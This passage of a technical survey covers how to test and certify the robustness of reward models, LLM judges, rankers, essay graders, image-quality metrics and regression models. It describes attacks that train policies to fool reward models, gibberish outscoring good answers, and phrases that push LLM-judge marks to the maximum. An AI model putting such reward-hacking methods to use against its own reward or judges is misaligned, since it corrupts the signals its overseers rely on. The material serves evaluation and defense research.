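Suppose λ is 10. An answer that scores 1 with the target (R₁) and −2 with the second model (R₂) earns 1 + 20 = 21 if it passes the threshold. An excellent answer that scores 3 with both earns 3 − 30 = −27. The policy therefore learns to write answers the two models disagree about. Once an answer passes the threshold, lowering R₂ by one point adds as much reward as raising R₁ by ten, so the attack doesn't look for the answers the target overrates the most.

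Disagreement between reward models is a poor sign of quality for ordinary answers. In a simulation where a third reward model supplied the true quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for these answers. For answers produced by the attack it was −0.70, so large disagreements usually meant a bad answer.

Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against three of the top reward models on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the policy's answer and a judge preferred the other answer. The table gives the success rate according to four people, who judged 50 pairs per attack, and two language models, which judged 128. It also includes results for TextFooler's synonym swaps and for a policy trained for three times as long as was useful.

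| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Synonym swaps | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Overtrained policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Synonym swaps | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Overtrained policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Synonym swaps | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Overtrained policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
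| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM was by far the most successful attack on every target, but the choice of judge could greatly change its measured success rate. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate was 24% when Llama 405B judged and 83% when people did. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

The three reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the other models, so bad answers found by attacking one reward model would be a poor test of another.

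The researchers also used the attack for adversarial training. After two rounds, each adding about 1,000 pairs, the attack no longer worked on the new reward model. Policies trained with this model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, although their best quality rose only slightly. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. As with the rankers, resistance to an attack used in training is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks, so the longer period of policy improvement is better evidence of robustness.

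### Which errors each test can find

| Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting existing answers | Reliance on wording or format, with the same changes for every model | Errors nobody thought to test for |
| Search guided by the reward model | Fluent good answers that score too low, and fluent bad ones that score too high | Text the language model is unlikely to write |
| Policy trained against the reward model | Strange answers unlike anything in a test set | Good answers that score too low, and errors the second model shares |

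A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Tiwari and colleagues found that changes of style moved the scores of process reward models by less than 0.1, but the same models often failed to detect corrupted logic, and gradient attacks raised their scores for invalid reasoning. Testing with style changes alone would have missed the weakness that led to policies solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

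Adv-RM can't find an error that both of its reward models make. An attack wouldn't need the second model if its answers were certain to be bad. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model and converted its output into meaningless text before scoring. They attacked the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48, while the gibberish averaged 33.64 with one kind of conversion and 43.78 with another.

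This proves that the top-ranked model makes enormous errors on some inputs, but ordinary training might not run into them, because a policy starts out writing normal language and developers usually penalize it for drifting far from that. A test that stays closer to normal answers is probably more relevant for predicting reward hacking.

### Image-quality metrics

Developers also tune systems to raise automatic scores outside language-model training. An image-quality metric predicts how good a picture will look to people. Some video encoders have a setting that adjusts the compression to raise such a score. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, warn that this can make the video look worse. They also note that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used image quality to rank pictures, which gives publishers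 a reason to inflate their images' scores.

Researchers ran nine attacks on 15 metrics that score an image's quality without comparing it to an undistorted original. Most of the attacks use the metric's gradient, as with other regression models. Three instead add one fixed pattern to every image. If the same pattern raises the scores of a beach, a face and a street, the metric is responding to something other than how good each picture looks.

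All 15 metrics were vulnerable. On a common scale where unaltered images score from about 0 to 1, the average rise in score ranged from 0.10 to 2.59 across metrics, with a median of 0.33. The most vulnerable metric scored altered images far above any unaltered image. Resistance to one attack was again a poor guide to resistance to others. HYPER-IQA's scores hardly changed in response to the fixed patterns, but it was among the five metrics most affected by multi-step gradient attacks.

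The scores rose, very likely without the pictures looking any better, since the attacks weren't designed to improve them. But no viewers rated the altered images. Antsiferova and colleagues used simple formulas that measure how much an altered image differs from the original, and these don't distinguish improvement from damage.

Later attacks are designed to make the change harder to notice. *SEGA* (2025) builds its perturbations on metrics the attacker can inspect, filters out the more noticeable changes, and uses the result against a metric the attacker can't inspect. It raises scores below 50 out of 100 and lowers those above 50, so every score has room to change. Its definition of success assumes that people would give both versions the same rating.

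Researchers now also study defenses in their own right. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) compares 25 defenses, using 14 attacks on seven image-quality metrics. It includes adaptive attacks, which take the defense into account, so a defense can't do well merely by blocking attacks designed for an undefended metric.

### Essay graders

Students have long tried to fool essay graders, and many of their tricks need no computation. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) tested graders with the kinds of bluffing that students use in exams. Neither older systems built on hand-chosen features nor neural networks detected it. Accuracy on honest essays can't reveal this problem because those essays contain few such tricks.

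An automatic essay grader is overstable if its score stays the same when the essay stops making sense, and oversensitive if a small change moves the score a lot. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) suggests that the graders it examined have both faults because they treat an essay largely as a collection of words instead of a connected argument. For example, a grader that only counted words would give an essay the same mark after someone shuffled all its sentences.

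Language models now do some of this grading. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tests such systems on features unrelated to the skill the exam is supposed to measure. Which features are unrelated depends on that skill. Spelling, for example, matters in a writing exam but perhaps not in a science exam.

*Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that both older graders and language models typically overlook harmful content when they assign scores. A high mark for a well-argued harmful essay is an error if the marking rules require acceptable content, but it may be correct if they cover only structure and evidence.

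### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

A language model can judge a text by giving it a mark, say from 1 to 5, or by choosing the better of two texts. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) found that adding a short phrase could push marks close to the maximum almost regardless of the text being judged, while the same kind of attack barely affected pairwise choices.

Their explanation is that an attack on an absolute mark only has to find one input to which the judge is overly sensitive, while in a comparison the added text has to work against whatever text is on the other side. Greater accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the pairwise judge's robustness. It was more accurate in some of the tests, but it was also more robust on a dialogue task where the two methods were about equally accurate.

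However, Raina and colleagues compared the two methods on only one small model. They tried their attacks on larger judges only when those judges gave absolute marks, with mixed success, and newer models have since replaced all the judges they used.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods without an attack. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. In 3,662 of them, the absolute scores were tied although one answer was known to be better. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it chose one answer 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Ties are also a security problem, because raising one of several top-scoring answers by a single point makes it the winner.

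But a pairwise choice can also be nearly random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, neither of which was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners, but often reversed their choice when asked again. This is compatible with the GPT-5 result, because a comparison can reveal a difference in quality that the scores don't show only if there is one.

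These reversals can distort a robustness test. If a judge reverses its verdict on 15% of pairs when given the same input again, an attack that has no effect will appear to succeed on about 15% of them. The tester should first repeat the judgments on unaltered pairs and report the reversal rate next to the attack's success rate.

The result also depends on the other text in the pair. Many evaluations compare every answer with one fixed reference answer, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge. One reason is that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so A looks better when the anchor is B than when it is C.

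*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures a judge's robustness by how often it contradicts itself. It reports how often the judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, and how far its verdicts are from the nearest consistent ranking. Neither measure needs human ratings. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both, even though anyone could fool it by adding words to the worse answer.

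### Finding something to compare the score with

In a pairwise test, a model fails when it ranks the worse item above the better one. For a model that scores one image or essay at a time, there is no comparable point at which a change in score becomes a failure. If the score rises from 62 to 70, a tester needs outside evidence to know whether the rise was wrong.

Human ratings of the altered item are the most direct evidence. *BiRQA* (2026) explains why they are difficult to use for image quality. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attack, but its quality may have changed slightly, so the old rating may no longer apply. Studies also collect ratings in different ways, so researchers have to match the scales again for every set of images. Estimating the new quality with another metric avoids the expense of new ratings, but an attack may cause errors in that metric too.

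Alternatively, the tester can supply a second item known to be better and check whether an attack makes the worse item outscore it. For an image metric, the tester can save the same photograph with light and heavy compression, then attack the heavily compressed copy. For an essay grader, the tester can take an essay that teachers scored 3 out of 5 and try to push it above one they scored 5, using only changes that no teacher would reward. The result depends partly on the gap between the two items, since an essay marked 3 needs a much smaller undeserved rise to overtake a 4 than a 5.

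## Turning attack results into a robustness figure

An attack produces one result per input: whether the model failed, how large a change or how many steps it took to make the model fail, or how far the output moved. Testers can combine these results into one figure in several ways, which can rank the same two models differently.

### One budget or all of them

Suppose an attack looks for the smallest change that makes a model fail on each of four inputs, and finds changes of size 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. If d(x) is the size found for input x and n is the number of inputs, the success rate at budget ε is

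success rate(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε) / n

The rate is 50% at a budget of 0.03 and 75% at 0.1. A single rate is enough when the threat model fixes the budget, for example when a site lets sellers add at most 25 words. Otherwise, the tester should plot the rate against the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every input.

The tester can also report the mean smallest change, here 0.05, or the median, here 0.035. The mean equals the area under the curve that shows the share of inputs surviving at each budget, so one very resistant input can raise it a lot. The median is less sensitive to such inputs.

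Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show how much a ranking can depend on the budget. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at ten different ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places. At the standard budget of 0.5, one model had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another 58.9%. But the second model held up better against larger changes, so the area under its curve was slightly larger (60.4 against 59.5, where 100 is the score from combining the best result for each image). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that the order of two models can also change with the number of attack iterations.

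The area under the curve gives large budgets as much weight as small ones, so a tester who uses it should stop the curve at the largest budget that still leaves the right answer unchanged.

### Steps to failure

For text attacks, researchers often count search steps instead of measuring the size of the change. A search has to stop somewhere, and the tester then needs a rule for the inputs on which it found nothing. Tamber and colleagues stopped at 512 steps and recorded each unsuccessful attack as 512. (The caption of their main results table describes the averages as steps for a successful attack, but their method section explains the cap.)

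Averages calculated in this way can hide large differences. Suppose model X fails on half its inputs at step 100 and never fails on the rest, while model Y fails on every input at step 300:

| | Success rate | Mean steps, limit of 250 | Mean steps, limit of 512 | Mean steps, limit of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 175 | 306 | 562 |
| Model Y | 100% (0% with a limit of 250) | 250 | 300 | 300 |

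With a limit of 512, the means are nearly equal, although the attack succeeds every time against Y and only half the time against X. Y looks more robust with a limit of 250, and X looks more robust with a limit of 1,024. Leaving out the unsuccessful attacks doesn't help, because X's mean would then be 100 and X would look three times as fragile as Y.

Two of the hardened models that Tamber and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. Random edits took an average of 273 steps against the reranker and 276 against the reward model, but they succeeded on 80.8% of texts for the first and only 62.7% for the second. If unsuccessful attacks count as 512 steps, the successful ones took about 216 steps for the reranker and 136 for the reward model. Attacks on the reward model therefore succeeded less often but took fewer steps when they did. Readers can work this out only because the researchers published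 success rates alongside the means.

Plotting the share of inputs on which the model has failed by each step avoids the problem. The median number of steps also avoids it if the attack succeeds on more than half the inputs, because the step limit then doesn't affect the median.

### Average and worst shifts

For a regression model, the attack gives the largest shift it can find for each input. The tester can report the mean or the maximum of these shifts. Suppose an attack on one temperature model moves each of 100 forecasts by 1 degree, while an attack on another moves 99 forecasts by 0.5 degrees and one by 50.5. The mean shift is 1 degree for both models, but the maximum is 1 degree for the first and 50.5 degrees for the second.

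The term "worst-case" can hide this difference. One of the standard definitions that Carlini and colleagues give averages the worst loss for each input, so a model can have a good worst-case figure and still fail badly on a few inputs. The maximum over all inputs, by contrast, depends on a single input and tends to grow as the tester adds more inputs. A high percentile, such as the shift that 95% of inputs stay below, is a useful compromise.

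The best main figure depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Main figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A number in real units | Mean and 95th-percentile shift | Small shifts that cross an important limit, such as freezing point |
| A score for comparing items | Share of correctly ordered pairs that the attack reverses | Large shifts that leave the order unchanged |
| A rank | Share of items that reach a chosen position, for each number of edits | Moves elsewhere in the list |

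### Comparing models with different scales

Shifts in degrees or meters need no conversion, but reward models and rankers have arbitrary scales. The usual remedy is to divide the shift by the standard deviation of the model's scores on unaltered inputs:

normalized shift = |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / (standard deviation of clean scores)

Suppose an attack moves one model's scores by 0.1 and another's by 1, and the scores have standard deviations of 0.2 and 4. Dividing each shift by its model's standard deviation gives normalized shifts of 0.5 and 0.25, so the second model's shift is ten times as large before normalization but half as large after it. Tamber and colleagues used the same idea to compare rewards during reinforcement learning. Before training, they scored the original language model's answers with each reward model, then used the mean and standard deviation of those scores to put the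 rewards on a common scale.

Both models have to score the same clean inputs, and the tester has to choose which scores to include in the standard deviation. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer, which raises the standard deviation across all prompts. If it is 4 but two answers to one prompt differ by only 0.5, a shift of 1 is just 0.25 standard deviations, yet it can reverse their order. When the model's job is to compare answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation should be calculated from answers to the same prompt.

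Dividing by the spread also can't correct for a scale that is compressed at one end. Some models convert their raw score to a number between 0 and 1, and near 1 a large change in the raw score barely changes the result. Ranks and inversions don't have this problem. If there are no competing items, the tester can use percentiles of the clean scores instead and report, for example, that the attack moved an essay from the 30th percentile to the 90th.

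### Random changes of the same size

Suppose an attack moves a forecast by 3 degrees. If random noise as large as the attack's change to the input moves the forecast by 2.5 degrees, the model is sensitive to almost any change. If the noise moves it by 0.05 degrees, the model is sensitive in only a few directions, which ordinary measurement errors will rarely hit.

One random change per input measures this ordinary sensitivity. To find out whether the attack's search method helps, the tester should also give random sampling as many tries as the attack had and keep the best result. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per input. For text, the random edits should match the attack's edits in kind and number, because comparing synonym swaps with random typos would partly measure the difference between synonyms and typos.

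### When the gradient disappears

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. Suppose an automatic grader computes its mark with the linear model from the earlier sections, which has 100 weights of ±0.1, and then rounds the mark to a whole number. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded mark, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack would have a success rate of 0%. But with a budget of 0.06 per feature, an attacker can move the unrounded mark by 0.6 in either direction. Since the nearest rounding boundary is never more than 0.5 away, the attacker can change the mark of every essay.

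Researchers made this kind of mistake repeatedly in the 2010s. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on hiding the gradient, often unintentionally. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some papers combined with their defense.

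Athalye and colleagues found three causes, each with its own remedy:

- **A step with no useful slope**, such as rounding. The attacker runs the model as usual but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth one that gives nearly the same result. For the grader, this means ignoring the rounding.
- **Randomness in the model.** The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **A very long calculation**, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the long calculation.

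Regression models can have these features without anyone intending a defense. The weather model GenCast, for example, combines randomness with a long calculation.

### Evaluation is still difficult

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that measuring progress has become harder since researchers turned to large language models. With image classifiers, the attacker's goal and the permitted changes were clear, and automated attacks could follow a gradient. For language models, researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer, the attacker can usually write anything, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Companies also update their models unannounced, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

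Rankers and reward models avoid part of this difficulty because, as Tamber and colleagues point out, a tester can check directly whether a worse text outscores a better one. But the attack still has to search over words, and gradients guide that search much less well than they guide a search over pixels. A failed attack on a ranker is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier.

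Tests that use a language model to check each success can also overstate the success rate, because a larger search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attacks meant to make chat models produce harmful answers. Testers usually count such an attack as successful if a judge flags any one of many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that produces 100 independent harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. When the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers, the success rates of several attacks fell significantly.

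The same can happen when a language model judges whether a high-scoring answer is really bad, as in some tests of reward models. If the reported success rate is 80% and people confirm only 60% of a random sample of those successes, a better estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, assuming the judge misses few real successes. Attacks are therefore guaranteed not to underestimate robustness only if every counted success is a real failure.

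Measuring robustness is still an unsolved problem for image classifiers too. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, describes robustness figures as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks all use gradients and can't reliably test a model whose gradients are hidden.

### Checking the attack on a ranker or regression model

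Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a hidden gradient, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer set of checks. Most of them also apply to rankers and regression models, with some changes.

A search that keeps its best result can't lose a success by running longer, so if the success rate drops with more steps, that suggests a bug or a comparison between separate random runs. If doubling the number of steps still raises the rate, the search was too short. On standard image tests, the success rate of white-box attacks usually levels off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

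The size of the permitted change should stay fixed during this check. *RobustBlack* (2024) quadrupled the computation for two black-box attacks that had worked poorly against an adversarially trained network, while keeping the perturbation limit at 4/255. It concluded that too little computation wasn't the reason for the poor results. For text attacks, the number of edits should stay fixed. The retriever test with a small and a large search didn't do this.

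An attack with a very large budget should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the input entirely. Against a ranker, the attacker could replace the page with a slightly improved copy of the top result. That success would not be a fault in the ranker, but if the attack's search can't raise the page's rank with unlimited edits, the search isn't working. This check doesn't apply to attacks that can only insert text, because the original page stays in place.

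With an unlimited budget, an attacker could turn any test input to a regression model into any other, so the largest shift for an input must be at least the gap between its clean output and the most distant clean output in the test set. If the forecasts in the test set range from −5 to 30 degrees, an attack on a forecast of 10 degrees should be able to move it by at least 20. The tolerance must also be a shift the model can produce, because no attack can move a forecast by 15 degrees if the model's outputs only range from 10 to 20.

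A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since an attacker with full access can also run any black-box attack. For images, a stronger black-box result suggests that the gradient is hidden. For text, it may only mean that the gradient predicts the effect of a word swap poorly, which could explain why swaps guided by a language model beat gradient-guided swaps against the reward model. In either case, the white-box attack wasn't the strongest available, so the tester should combine the results of both attacks.

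Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does. Suppose one attack succeeds on inputs 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on inputs 31 to 70. Each has a success rate of 40%, but at least one of them succeeds on 70% of the inputs. An average over attacks, such as the composite score for image rankers, would not show this combined rate.

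Testing the attack on a model with a deliberate weakness also helps. For example, the tester could change a ranker so that it adds a large bonus for one unusual word. If the attack is allowed to use that word but doesn't find it, its failure against the real ranker is weak evidence that the real ranker is robust.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues don't cover every case of a hidden gradient, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. Their paper focuses on defenses that add random noise inside the network.

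### What a report must state

Readers can interpret a robustness figure only if they know how the tester obtained it. These two invented examples contain the minimum:

| | Search ranker | Temperature model |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | An irrelevant passage reaches the top ten | The forecast moves by more than 2 °C |
| Permitted changes | Up to 20 swapped words, with people confirming that the passage is still irrelevant | Up to 0.1 °C at each sensor, with the true weather unchanged |
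| Search effort and access | 5,000 scored versions per passage; attacker sees scores only | 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts; full access |
| Clean performance | NDCG over the first ten results | Average error in °C |
| Sampling of inputs | 200 random queries from a search log, with one passage each from positions 51–100 | 500 random days from ten winters |
| Result, with 95% interval | 60% (53% to 67%) | 12% (9% to 15%) |

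Clean performance matters because an attack's success rate usually leaves out inputs the model already got wrong. Suppose one reward model orders 70 of 100 pairs correctly and an attack reverses 35 of them, while another orders 90 correctly and the attack reverses 50. The second model still orders more pairs correctly under attack (40 versus 35), although the attack's higher success rate against it (56% versus 50%) makes it look less robust.

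The sampling description should list any inputs the tester removed and why. It should also say how many came from the same source, because three passages for one query are not three independent tests. When inputs share a query, the tester can calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole queries at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. A success rate of zero also needs an interval, because an attack that fails on all 100 inputs in a random sample could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

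These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. If the attack or the model involves randomness, the tester should repeat the test with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. Neither the intervals nor the repeated tests correct for a weak attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Adding more inputs would only narrow the interval around that overly favorable figure.

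## Proving a bound instead of searching for failures

When an attack finds no failure, a better attack might still find one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the output by more than a stated amount. A weak certificate can make a model look more fragile than it is, because the model may be stable well beyond the certified radius.

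The hand calculation for the linear model with 100 weights of ±0.1 was a certificate, because it proved that no change of up to 0.06 per feature can move the model's total by more than 0.6. Large neural networks are too complicated for an exact calculation, so the leading method for them is randomized smoothing, which replaces the model with an average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input.

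### Smoothing a classifier

To smooth a classifier, the developer makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of copies given each label can't change much. This holds for any classifier, whatever its internal structure.

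*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) gives the certified radius for two classes as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if the winning label gets 90% of the votes and 1.16 if it gets 99%. R is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, as are the other radii for numerical inputs in this section.

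### Why a plain average isn't enough

Regression outputs can be averaged instead of put to a vote, but rare, extreme outputs can make the average unstable. Suppose a model outputs 20 on almost every noisy copy and 1,000,000 on one copy in 10 million, for an average of about 20.1. If an attacker moves the input by 1.5σ toward the region with the extreme outputs, those outputs can rise to one copy in 10,000, which increases the average to about 120.

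A known output range limits how far an attacker can move the average of the noisy predictions, but the resulting guarantee is often too loose to be useful. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the median instead. Suppose a model's noisy outputs lie between 0 and 100 and average 50, and an attacker can move the input by up to half the standard deviation of the added noise. The range alone guarantees only that the average stays between 31 and 69. The median is guaranteed to stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the outputs the model gives when noise is added to the clean input. If those outputs are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 1, the median stays between 49.5 and 50.5.

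Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing to certify object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture. They bounded each coordinate of a box separately, then checked whether the worst box within those bounds still overlapped enough with the true one. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) applies the same kind of smoothing to watermarks.

Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, propose α-smoothing, a compromise between the average and the median. It discards a share α of the noisy outputs at each end and averages the rest. The user first defines an acceptable range for the output. Suppose 90% of noisy outputs fall in that range and the method draws 50 of them. In the worst case, a single bad output left after trimming can push the average outside the range. Without trimming,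 all 50 would therefore have to be acceptable, and the probability of that is about 0.5%. If the method discards the top and bottom 20%, the result is acceptable with a probability of at least 99%.

When the method was tested on a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph, the images with little or no certified radius tended to have poor lighting, awkward angles or obstructed views.

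### A radius from the variance

Zhang and Frank keep the plain average and control extreme outputs through their variance. They estimate C, the variance of the model's outputs over noisy copies of the clean input, and ask how far the average could move for any model with that variance. The certified radius for a tolerance τ is

R = σ √ln(1 + τ²/C)

They derive it with the calculus of variations, by finding the model whose average would move the most. There is also a shorter route to the same formula. Write f for the original model, g for its smoothed average, z for the clean input, and p₀ and p₁ for the probability densities of the noisy copies before and after the attacker moves the input by δ. Then

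g(z + δ) − g(z) = average of [f(x) − g(z)] × [p₁(x)/p₀(x) − 1]

where the average runs over noisy copies x of the clean input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. The first factor has a root mean square of √C. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length R, the second has a root mean square of √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). So the output moves by at most

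√C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

and setting this equal to τ and solving for R gives the formula.

Suppose σ = 0.5, C = 4 and τ = 5, so the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 2 and the user accepts a shift of up to 5. Then R = σ√ln(1 + τ²/C) = 0.5 × √ln(7.25) ≈ 0.70, so no perturbation shorter than 0.70 can move the smoothed output by more than 5. Doubling the tolerance to 10 raises the radius only to 0.90, because the worst-case shift grows exponentially with R²/σ².

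If C stays fixed, the radius R grows in proportion to the noise level σ. But noisier copies usually produce more varied outputs, which raises C, so more noise doesn't always give a larger radius.

### Adding the gradient

The variance alone doesn't show whether the outputs vary because the model has a steady slope or because it has a few sharp jumps, and the formula has to assume the worse case. Zhang and Frank tighten the bound by also measuring G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient. The largest possible shift becomes

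√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

The second term is the shift due to the slope, and the first is the most that the rest of the variance could add. The certified radius is the largest R for which their sum stays within τ.

In the example, a gradient of length 4 accounts for 0.5² × 4² = 4, which is all of the variance. Zhang and Frank prove that this is possible only if the model is linear. Changing the output of a linear model with a slope of 4 by 5 takes a perturbation of length 5/4, so the radius rises from 0.70 to 1.25. The table gives the radius for other gradients, with σ, C and τ unchanged.

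| Length of the gradient | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Not measured | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 2.25 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 3.9 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.25 |

A steeper model gets a larger radius here only because the total variance is fixed, so a steeper slope leaves less variance for sudden jumps. Most of the gain comes just before the model becomes exactly linear. A tester working from samples wouldn't get the full gain, because the method uses a cautious upper estimate of C. If that estimate were 4.1 instead of 4, the radius would be 0.89, even for an exactly linear model.

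The tester can estimate the smoothed model's gradient without access to the original model's gradients, by multiplying each noisy output by the noise that produced it, averaging the results and dividing by σ². The bound uses only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate than its direction.

The estimates are also the weak point of the guarantee. Zhang and Frank calculate their margins of error with a normal approximation, which they acknowledge isn't strictly valid for a finite number of samples. For the model that outputs 1,000,000 on one copy in 10 million, a test with 10,000 samples would have a 99.9% chance of producing only outputs of 20. The estimated variance would then be zero and the certified radius unlimited, although a shift of 1.5σ can move the average by 100. Zhang and Frank also have a version of their method that limits this danger by using a known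 output range.

### Which prediction the guarantee protects

Zhang and Frank object that α-smoothing centers the acceptable range on the original model's output instead of the smoothed prediction the user receives. Suppose the original model predicts 20 degrees, the smoothed model predicts 24 and the tolerance is 5. A guarantee centered on 20 allows anything from 15 to 25, so an attacker could lower the forecast from 24 to 15 without violating it, but a rise from 24 to 26 would count as a failure.

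Centering the range on 24 instead isn't a simple fix, because the proof for α-smoothing requires a center that doesn't depend on the random noise, and the smoothed prediction does. Zhang and Frank's formula avoids this problem by bounding the change in the smoothed prediction directly.

The objection matters most when smoothing changes the prediction a lot. If the original and smoothed models almost agree on clean inputs, the two kinds of guarantee are nearly the same.

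### Results on rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank compared the methods on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. They used 100 test images and gave each method the noise level that produced its largest average radius. Their own methods also used the known output range. The last column shows the share of images on which the prediction was within 10 degrees of the truth and the certified radius was at least 0.15.

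| Method | Noise σ | Average certified radius | Accurate and certified to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |
| Mean and variance | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |

With the gradient, Zhang and Frank's method certified a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 of the 100 images, but it did worse than α-smoothing when the gradient was left out. α-smoothing certified nothing on 6 images at its best noise level, and nothing on any image once σ reached 0.5.

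The comparison isn't perfectly even. Both methods used a probability of 0.9, but in α-smoothing this is the chance that a prediction lands in the acceptable range, while in Zhang and Frank's method it is the confidence in the estimated variance and gradient. The guarantees also have different centers.

They ran a similar test on an existing model that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years and no retraining. The average radius was 2.15 for their full method and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of 100 images. But the best noise level was again 0.75, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and noise that strong probably hides much of a small photograph. The smoothed model's accuracy should therefore be reported with the radius, as in the last column for the digits.

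### Comparing the certificate with an attack

A model's true robustness lies between the radius a certificate proves and the distance at which an attack succeeds. Zhang and Frank ran projected gradient descent against their smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5. On 18 of the 100 images, the attack found no failure within a distance of 5. On the other 82, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.504. The ratio of attack distance to certified radius averaged 3.4.

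This gap could come from a conservative certificate or a weak attack. The variance formula has to cover every model with the measured statistics, including ones nobody would train, so a real network is probably more stable than its certificate guarantees. But a stronger attack might have succeeded at a shorter distance.

The attack succeeded inside the certified radius on two images, once at 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to errors in the estimated statistics and consider two failures in 100 consistent with their 95% confidence level. Developers can check a certificate the same way, because any success inside the radius means either an unlucky sample or a mistake in the proof or the code.

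### Certifying a search ranking

For a ranker, the usual certificate guarantees that no permitted word change can lift a lower-ranked document into the top K. Checking every combination is impossible, since a passage with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each has about 95 trillion versions.

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* introduced the first method for this in 2022, called CertDR. Its attacker may replace every word in a document with a listed synonym. The method works as follows:

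1. Give each word a list of close synonyms.
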